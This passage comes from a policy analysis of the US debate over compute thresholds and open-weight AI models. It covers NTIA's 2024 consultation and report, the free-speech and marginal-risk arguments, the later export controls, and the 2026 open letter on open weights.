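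The word "solely" leaves room for compute as one measure among several. Such a varied group of signatories probably could not have agreed on a stronger position. The free-market R Street Institute signed, as did Data & Society and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which are more inclined to favour regulation of technology companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that includes Castro's centre, also signed. Two days later Castro told NTIA that the government should oppose any rules on developing or sharing models, so at least one signatory opposed regulation much more strongly than the group's shared position did.

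These overlaps also make the answers less independent than they look. CDT attached the letter to its comment, and Chilson and Whitehair endorsed what it said about the benefits of open models. Mozilla provided the letter's other contact. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) signed the letter and filed separate comments. Joelle Pineau signed as an academic at McGill University, and Meta quoted her in its own comment as its vice president for AI research.

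No open-weight model had come close to the 10^26 threshold, so using it to test which weights were risky to publish would have identified none of the models whose effects NTIA had to study. The threshold would not have helped NTIA much with a report due in July even if, as a defender could argue, it was meant for future models.

NTIA had pointed out that the Secretary could change the threshold, and the civil society letter was addressed to the Secretary. Hugging Face, Castro, the Abundance Institute and the letter's signatories had a good opportunity to ask for limits on that power, but none of them did, and none suggested a different threshold.

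### The free speech argument

CDT mentioned operation counts only on the last page of its 40-page submission, in a discussion of the First Amendment. Its argument begins with the legal battles over encryption in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption software is protected speech. CDT expected the same protection to cover the code behind open models and possibly the weights. If so, a government restricting publication would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction will directly reduce it. CDT thought courts would be sceptical of a rule based on operation counts, because it would cover models without any showing that they were dangerous.

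The legal basis is less settled than this suggests. CDT also quoted at length from an appeals court opinion in another encryption case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but the court withdrew that opinion later that year when it agreed to rehear the case. CDT acknowledged that weights also differ from source code in a way that may matter to judges. The courts had stressed that programmers can read code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read weights directly. The free speech case would have been easier to make if models were no longer black boxes, as the signatories of the November letter to President Biden had claimed.

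Chilson and Whitehair were more confident. They compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and borrowed an analogy from an earlier ruling in the Bernstein case, that a player piano's paper roll holds music even though its holes instruct only the piano. CDT reached the same result by a different argument. It said that users can produce a vast range of writing and images from a set of weights, so the weights may deserve more protection than encryption code does.

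Even if the courts accepted all this, the order's reporting duty would be one of the easier rules to defend. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) ranked the government's options by constitutional risk and put requiring a licence before publication as the riskiest. It considered disclosure to a regulator for a compelling purpose safer than disclosure to the public, and rules for commercial publishers safer than rules for non-commercial ones. CDT was unsure about reports due before a model's release. A court might see them as a way for officials to pressure a publisher, or might accept that the government needs to know about a serious risk in time to act.

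CDT's list also poses a problem for people who would replace compute with tests of what a model can do. CDT argued that the government can more safely require developers to disclose plain facts about a model's development than judgements about what it may express. The number of operations used in training is a plain fact. A test of whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen measures what it expresses, and CDT warned that compulsory disclosure of a model's performance on undesirable scientific knowledge would raise serious constitutional questions. Capability tests fit the danger more closely than operation counts, but they also bring the government closer to regulating what a model may say.

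### Regulating uses instead

Some commenters thought that no measurement of a model could be a good basis for regulation. Chilson had told Congress six days before the deadline that the President had no power to demand the reports. In their comment to NTIA, Chilson and Whitehair answered question 8(a), on balancing innovation and security, but skipped 8(b) and 8(c). The omission follows from their argument that the risks NTIA had listed all arise when somebody uses a model, and that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose technology in advance. They wanted the government instead to punish harmful uses after the fact, mostly under existing laws. For example, a lender that discriminates by race breaks the law whether it uses an open model, a closed model or no model at all.

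Chilson and Whitehair's main analogy was electricity. Governments regulate power stations and transmission lines for the dangers of generating and transmitting power. They do not expect power stations to prevent house fires caused by bad wiring, which they leave to building standards, licensed electricians and the courts. Similarly, the two argued, rules for models should cover only the direct risks of developing them.

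The argument works well for lending, hiring and fraud, where a victim can complain and an offender can pay, but much less well for the dangers in the order's definition. A court cannot undo an epidemic, and someone prepared to start one will not be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. The utility analogy also does not fully fit open weights, because a developer cannot take back a published model the way a utility can disconnect a customer.

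Castro similarly argued that when bank robbers such as John Dillinger used cars to get away, the government improved the police instead of banning cars. But American states did register cars and require number plates, even for drivers who weren't suspected of any crime. The order's treatment of large models was closer to that than to a ban.

There are still good reasons to focus on uses. Castro suggested that the Department of Transportation write safety rules for self-driving vehicles, because general rules for image-recognition software would also cover thousands of unrelated products. CDT thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA would do more against biological weapons than guarding a model would. The Biden administration evidently agreed in part, since the order also called for better screening. The disagreement is about whether the government should rely on such measures alone.

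### What could replace compute?

In Question 8(c), the government asked for a better measure, and several commenters suggested tests. Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights, urged NTIA to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was already writing the order's testing guidance, on common ways of describing threats and testing models. Officials could then set "standard thresholds" for the results, which companies could use to decide whether to release a model. Meta did not object to thresholds as such, and it accepted that not every model should be open.

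MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds standard tests for AI systems, was developing safety tests at the time. Its safety working group included some companies that published their weights and some that did not. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, MLCommons recommended standardised benchmarks to reduce the risks of both open and closed models. It also argued that developers must stay free to publish weights, because the people who write safety benchmarks need open models.

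Hugging Face explained that a company offering a closed model through an online service can change it at any time, or alter users' requests before they reach it, so a test result from March may not describe the model people are using in April. Researchers who have the weights can run the same model on their own machines as often as they like. This is a good argument for making capable open models available to researchers, though it does not show that every model has to be open.

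However, Hugging Face and CDT both judged that existing tests were not ready to be relied on this heavily. Hugging Face thought that model evaluations should eventually play a major role in governance but were not yet "mature or robust enough", partly because test questions leak into training data. CDT thought it was still unclear what an audit of an AI system should consist of. It wanted the government to invest in measurement first, and meanwhile to watch the market for any model that had become significantly more dangerous to publish.

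The critics of compute thresholds had a better measure in mind but could not yet offer one. That is an argument for keeping the operation count as a first filter while NIST and others worked on the tests, much as Heim and Koessler recommended later in 2024. Hugging Face proposed something similar, with reporting first and heavier duties later, but wanted the reporting to be voluntary.

Hugging Face also suggested a measure based on how widely people use a model. Under its proposal, a model that runs on a very large amount of cloud computing, because of its size or its number of users, would face extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits. This still measures computing power, but counts what is used to run the model rather than to train it. Such a rule would have applied most obviously to services like ChatGPT, and hardly at all to a developer who posts weights and runs no service, so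 it would have suited Hugging Face's business. There is also a principled case for the rule, because the damage from a model that leaks private data or treats some groups unfairly grows with the number of people who use it. That argument does not extend to a model that could help with a biological attack, since one user is enough to cause the harm.

Hugging Face already used a simple threshold of this kind on its own site, where it required documentation for any model or dataset with more than 10,000 downloads. Its comment advised against single hard lines like this, but this one triggers only a mild duty, so it does little harm if it applies to the wrong model. Much the same is true of the order's threshold. The main practical difference is timing, since a model's downloads can be counted only after people have it.

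Another proposal was to leave the decision to officials. Hugging Face praised the European Union's AI Office for its power to decide case by case which models pose a systemic risk, and wanted an American body, preferably NIST, to take charge of standards and metrics with enough staff to keep up. Case-by-case decisions can take account of much more than one number. But they also give officials wide discretion, which many American critics of the order feared most, and a small developer can't predict an official's judgement the way it can predict its operation count.

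New America's Open Technology Institute advised NTIA to consider the full range of national security and foreign policy goals before recommending action against vaguely defined or narrow security risks. Stability AI, which publishes image-generation models, stressed that open models benefit competition and transparency, and added an annex on their economic value. SIIA (2024) filed a comment on the final day on behalf of its roughly 375 member companies. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, also drafted a comment, which it announced in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*.

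Most of these organisations had supported open models before NTIA asked, and several build, host or use them. The Abundance Institute disclosed that it was making its own tools with a model from Mistral, partly because it was cheap and partly to avoid depending on a company whose policies it might criticise. Their answers are good evidence of how supporters of openness reasoned about the threshold, but not of how opinion was divided overall. NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments, without sorting them by position. It had until 26 July to turn them into advice for the President.

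## What did the government conclude, and how much did the critics shape it?

The government's study, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended not restricting open weights for the time being, but monitoring them closely and keeping the option of restricting them later. It came out on 30 July, four days after it was due to reach the President. The agency based its advice largely on the 332 comments and on meetings with experts, including two public events.

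People who had feared licences or export controls on published models got neither, but they also got less than they wanted. In an endnote, NTIA counted the order's reporting duty among the "significant steps" the government had already taken towards better evidence. It also recommended audits that could become compulsory.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

The toughest of the three policies NTIA weighed was to restrict model weights by banning publication, controlling exports, licensing the firms that receive weights, or requiring developers to widen access in stages while they watched for harm. Restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who want weapons and stop foreign militaries from building on American work. But outsiders would lose much of their ability to inspect and improve models, and talent and investment might move abroad. The risks would also remain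 if other countries kept publishing weights.

At the other extreme, the government could accept or promote openness, for example with subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least. NTIA objected that officials would learn too little about new dangers and have fewer ways to deal with them, and that subsidies might well make some of them worse.

NTIA preferred monitoring but drew on both alternatives, keeping restriction as a later option and suggesting subsidies for open models, citing the national research resource that gives academics computing power. It acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive for the government and could be for small companies that had to supply information. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

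NTIA's central finding was that there was "not sufficient evidence" either to justify restrictions now or to rule them out for good. In practice this favors open release, because developers can go on publishing while the evidence is insufficient. NTIA defended that default, arguing that restrictions would burden the open-weight field heavily and so should require significant evidence of risk, and that a ban would also cut off much of the research that produces such evidence. Someone who believes that a single release could lead to an epidemic might put the burden of proof on those who want to publish, since releasing weights, unlike banning their release, is irreversible. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released.

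### How the monitoring would work

NTIA described a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. To collect evidence, the government would standardise tests, pay for research, and encourage or sometimes require audits. It would also keep a portfolio of specific risks. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign, and list possible responses in advance. They would then compare the evidence with the thresholds and intervene if the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit.

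In an appendix, NTIA works through one case, where a model helps a malicious person in the United States make a weapon. The warning signs are how much education that person still needs and how easily they can get the materials. The table lists the responses NTIA suggested officials might consider. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data.

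| Source of the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
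| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells, and the only option in two, where the law already controls the materials tightly. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the method and did not propose these particular thresholds. Unlike the threshold of 10^26 operations, the grid concerns what a person can do with the model's help, so it fits the danger much better. However, officials could fill it in only after experts had tested a finished model.

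### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the weights adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and existing tools. For example, if a model explains how to make a toxin, but people can easily find the same explanation with a search engine, the marginal risk is small.

The idea of marginal risk came to NTIA mainly through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and others. Those three academics had called the order good news for openness. NTIA quoted the paper's definition of marginal risk and cited the paper in about fifteen of its 286 endnotes. Another endnote lists 17 comments that recommended a focus on marginal risk, including those of Meta, Mozilla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on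 epidemics. The agreement was broad but not wholly independent of the paper. Its co-authors included Kevin Bankston of CDT and Joelle Pineau of Meta, and both organisations are on the list.

NTIA turned the idea into a demanding test. A risk counted only if an open model posed more of it than a comparable closed model, other technology, or AI models too small to meet the order's definition. To justify restricting a future model's weights, the model also had to pose more risk than the open models people had already downloaded.

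That last comparison has a weakness, because every release raises the baseline. If ten open models in a row each made an attack slightly easier, each might look harmless beside its predecessor, even though the tenth was far more dangerous than the first. NTIA did warn that it is unwise to release an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist. The grid in its appendix is a better protection, because the line between a doctorate and a bachelor's degree doesn't move when a new model comes out.

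NTIA found little marginal risk so far with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with them than people could get from the internet, and cited a red-team study by RAND, the research organisation that had helped to draft the order. It added that existing studies had not covered every model, and that models with specialised training data or better reasoning might change this finding. It called the marginal risk in cybersecurity unclear.

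NTIA was much firmer about sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, concluding that open models had increased this risk beyond what closed models and older tools allowed. But, as Hugging Face had told the agency, the models responsible were small. The main example, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's cutoff of 10 billion. Strictly speaking, this harm does not meet NTIA's own test, because models outside the order's definition were already causing it.

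### The policymaking runway

If the evidence against a model tends to come after its release, officials need a way to anticipate risks. NTIA proposed monitoring the best closed models, because open ones usually match them within months or years. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model gaining the same one. During that time, the government could test the closed model, decide whether the ability was dangerous, and repair whatever it threatened or restrict the release of open models that had it.

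The plan depends on how long the runway is, and NTIA did not settle on a figure. The commenters it quoted disagreed:

- The Center for AI Policy, which favours regulation, compared benchmark scores and estimated about a year and a half.
- Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, put the gap behind OpenAI's models at six months to a year.
- Stability AI argued that it was shrinking, from about 28 months for an open model to approach GPT-2 to about eight for Llama 2 to rival GPT-3.5.
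- Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI said that nobody could give a reliable general estimate.

Companies that publish models have a commercial reason to say they are close behind the leading models, but the claim is awkward for them in a debate about safety, because a shorter gap leaves officials less time to act.

NTIA's study took nine months. If open models had lagged closed ones by 18 months, the government could have begun a study of that length when a closed model gained a dangerous ability and still had nine months to act after finishing it. With the average lag of four months that Epoch AI has found since January 2026, open models would have caught up before the study was half done.

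To use the time before open models catch up with closed ones, officials must know what closed models can do, preferably before their release. NTIA pointed to the tests that the new U.S. AI Safety Institute was planning, and recommended audits of closed models more capable than the best open ones. The reports that the order required would mostly have concerned closed models, but under NTIA's plan they were also the best available warning about open ones. Supporters of open weights seldom considered that reports from companies like OpenAI or Google might allow the government to leave other developers alone.

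### What NTIA made of operation counts

NTIA had asked the public whether 10^26 operations was a useful long-term cutoff, but the figure does not appear in its final report. NTIA discussed compute in only one passage, on benchmarks, writing that the number of operations used in training gives "rough estimates of model capabilities" and can serve as a first step in finding models that deserve more scrutiny. Heim and Koessler defended a similar position that year.

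NTIA then argued that better algorithms, designs and processors might gradually make any numerical metric outdated. Its example was that Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 2 70B, which is evidence against the order's use of a parameter count but hardly against the use of an operation count. NTIA blurred the distinction between the two measures, and at one point also wrote "floating point operations per second" where it meant the total number of operations used in training.

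The agency wanted officials to consider ten factors: number of parameters, computing resources, training data, architecture and training methods, versatility, potential risks, access and adoption, "emergence" (abilities nobody trained the model to have), evaluated capabilities, and the types of information a model can process. It did not weight or rank them because their importance would vary with the situation. The list is a sensible guide for researchers, but it lacks the chief merit of the operation count, which let developers work out in advance whether a rule applied.

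In one endnote, NTIA discussed whether a threshold should move up or down, the question that had divided Ng and Mowshowitz, but left the choice open. It cited "Mosaic's Law", a claim by the former head of an AI company that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million would cost about $1.6 million three years later. Cheaper training could be a reason to narrow a rule, since a government cannot enforce it against a huge number of people. But better training methods could be a reason to widen it, as Mowshowitz had argued.

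### Which critics did NTIA listen to?

The endnotes show some of the critics' influence. The clearest case is marginal risk, where NTIA adopted the academics' concept, quoted their definition and used their paper throughout. NTIA also cited an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is not a model property*, for the advice that officials should ask whether they could prevent a harm better at a later stage than by restricting weights. Such later measures include controls on dangerous materials and better filters against fraudulent email. Socher and LeCun had wanted regulation of applications in 2023, but NTIA credited the academics.

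On free speech, NTIA cited comments from CDT, the Abundance Institute and Mozilla, and an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies that there is a general right to distribute weights. NTIA did not decide between them, but it suggested that a restriction based on something like a proven ability to evade human control would be easier to defend in court than one based on what a model expresses.

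Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind the best-known protest against the order, appears in two endnotes, both about competition. The firm had told NTIA that open models stop a few companies from acting as gatekeepers, and that relying on a few closed models creates a risk of widespread failure. NTIA accepted part of this. It expected open weights to help smaller companies build products, but thought them unlikely to change much at the top of the industry, where computing power is the obstacle. It also warned that open models might give a false impression of competition, and that large companies can use free software to entrench themselves.

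There is no documented evidence that the critics influenced what NTIA wrote about compute. The endnotes to that passage cite benchmark research, a blog post on the Llama models and an article about Moore's law, but none of the 332 comments. Delangue, Ng and Sinofsky had all said that a fixed number would measure the wrong thing or become outdated, and NTIA agreed that such numbers become outdated. But Llama 3 had come out since then, and NTIA could have reached that conclusion from its release. NTIA did not include Castro's statement that there was no evidence for compute thresholds, and it viewed such thresholds more favorably.

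Some of the agreement probably predates the consultation. Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, had earlier worked at CDT, New America's Open Technology Institute and Mozilla, all of which filed comments in favour of openness. Federal Trade Commission staff had also published a favourable note on open weights three weeks before the report, and NTIA quoted it. The consultation seems to have given a sympathetic agency a method and many examples, but it is much harder to show that it changed anyone's mind.

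NTIA also used comments about the risks of open models. It cited the Johns Hopkins centre's comment that users of Evo, a biological model, had fine-tuned it on virus data within a month of its release. It also cited OpenAI's comment that the company had been able to cut off foreign hackers because its models were closed.

### What the critics did not win

The signatories of the November 2023 letter had called the definition of a dual-use foundation model too broad. NTIA made nearly the opposite complaint, giving several examples of models that the definition missed, including Evo, which has 7 billion parameters, and biological tools with only hundreds of millions. It thought that sufficiently capable biological tools of any size should be part of the discussion.

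NTIA left open the possibility of regulating open models. It wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, with the results made public where possible. It also said officials should require audits of certain closed models where the law allowed. If the risks grew, officials might require a licence before release or order hosting websites to take some models down. NTIA mentioned export law as a possible basis for such limits but did not examine the legal questions in detail.

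Advocates of openness could therefore fairly cite the report's finding that the evidence did not support restrictions, while advocates of control could cite its statement that future evidence might, along with its list of measures. The critics got the result they wanted immediately, but any later limits depended on a future government paying for the monitoring, running the tests and acting on the results.

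### From export controls to promotion

Six months later, the Commerce Department had a chance to apply the advice of NTIA, its own agency. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which required developers to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This gave the threshold much more force than the order's reporting requirement had.

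Commerce exempted published weights and also closed models less powerful than the best open one, because a foreign buyer could already download something as good. The second exemption applies NTIA's reasoning about marginal risk in reverse, with an open model as the baseline for closed ones. A company that published a very strong model would therefore have freed its competitors' weaker closed models from the controls. The exemption for published weights matched NTIA's advice, but that does not prove NTIA caused it, because export law had long treated published information leniently, as CDT had pointed out.

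The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended the countries it had placed in a second tier. The withdrawal changed little for developers who published their weights.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan moved federal policy from monitoring open models towards promoting them. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It recommended easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also recommended that NTIA, which had considered restrictions on open models a year earlier, help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

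The plan kept some monitoring by asking a Commerce Department centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to test leading models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. But President Trump had already revoked the order and its reporting duty, so the cycle NTIA had described no longer had a compulsory source of evidence. The government now relied mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation to learn about unreleased closed models, which made it harder to know when the runway had begun.

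### Whose open models?

In 2024, NTIA worried that China and other rivals would use American open models to save money, strengthen their armed forces and get around the controls on chips. It wrote that many American open models were then more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. Two years later, US officials were worried about the large number of Americans using Chinese open models.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) cited its own study with OpenRouter, which found that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models, so its figures are poor evidence about people who use ChatGPT directly. The firm also reported more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. It concluded that China led in open models and that American policy should support domestic ones.

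In July 2026, reports appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. A few days later, on 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Without mentioning China, they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", expand access to computing power, and pay for shared datasets and tests. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with organising the letter and read it as an attempt to prevent any ban or limit the government might justify on safety grounds.

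The signatories included Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Mistral and Replit, which all had leaders or senior staff who had signed the 2023 letter to Biden. Microsoft's signature is more surprising, because its vice chair had supported licensing of AI in 2023. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and described them as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed a day later, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Anthropic did not, and published its own statement that Monday. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) recorded that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

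OpenAI and Google changed position quickly, which is evidence against the old theory that closed developers want the government to suppress open competitors, though signing takes little effort and both companies also publish some smaller models. The number of signatories is not very strong evidence either, because many have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out computers, and many of the smaller signatories build their products on open weights.

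The 2026 letter is more careful about safety than the 2023 letter, whose signatories had claimed that models were no longer black boxes. The new signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that once weights are released, the developer cannot control them and changes to them are hard to trace or reverse. They responded that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside testers find faults a closed company may miss. NTIA had made both arguments in 2024.

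The letter does not object to a compute threshold, and its signatories mention computing power only to ask for more of it. The debate had shifted from whether a large developer should report to the government to whether Americans could use certain published models at all. A ban on using those models would be far more restrictive than anything in the 2023 order, and it would not depend on how many operations a developer had used.

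A ban on foreign weights would also be hard to enforce. NTIA had warned that a country that bans open models would have to stop its citizens from downloading them, probably by blocking websites, and that this could help split the internet along national lines. Its scenario was one in which other governments imposed bans while the United States stayed open. In August, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, raised the related objection that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

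The signatories and NTIA differ most over timing. The letter calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means harms from models already in circulation, the protections will come too late to stop anyone from getting the weights. NTIA wanted officials to look at what closed models could do and act before open models caught up. Under that approach, the government would sometimes restrict a model that had hurt nobody, which is what the signatories feared. It would also need much better information about closed models than it could compel their developers to give in 2026.
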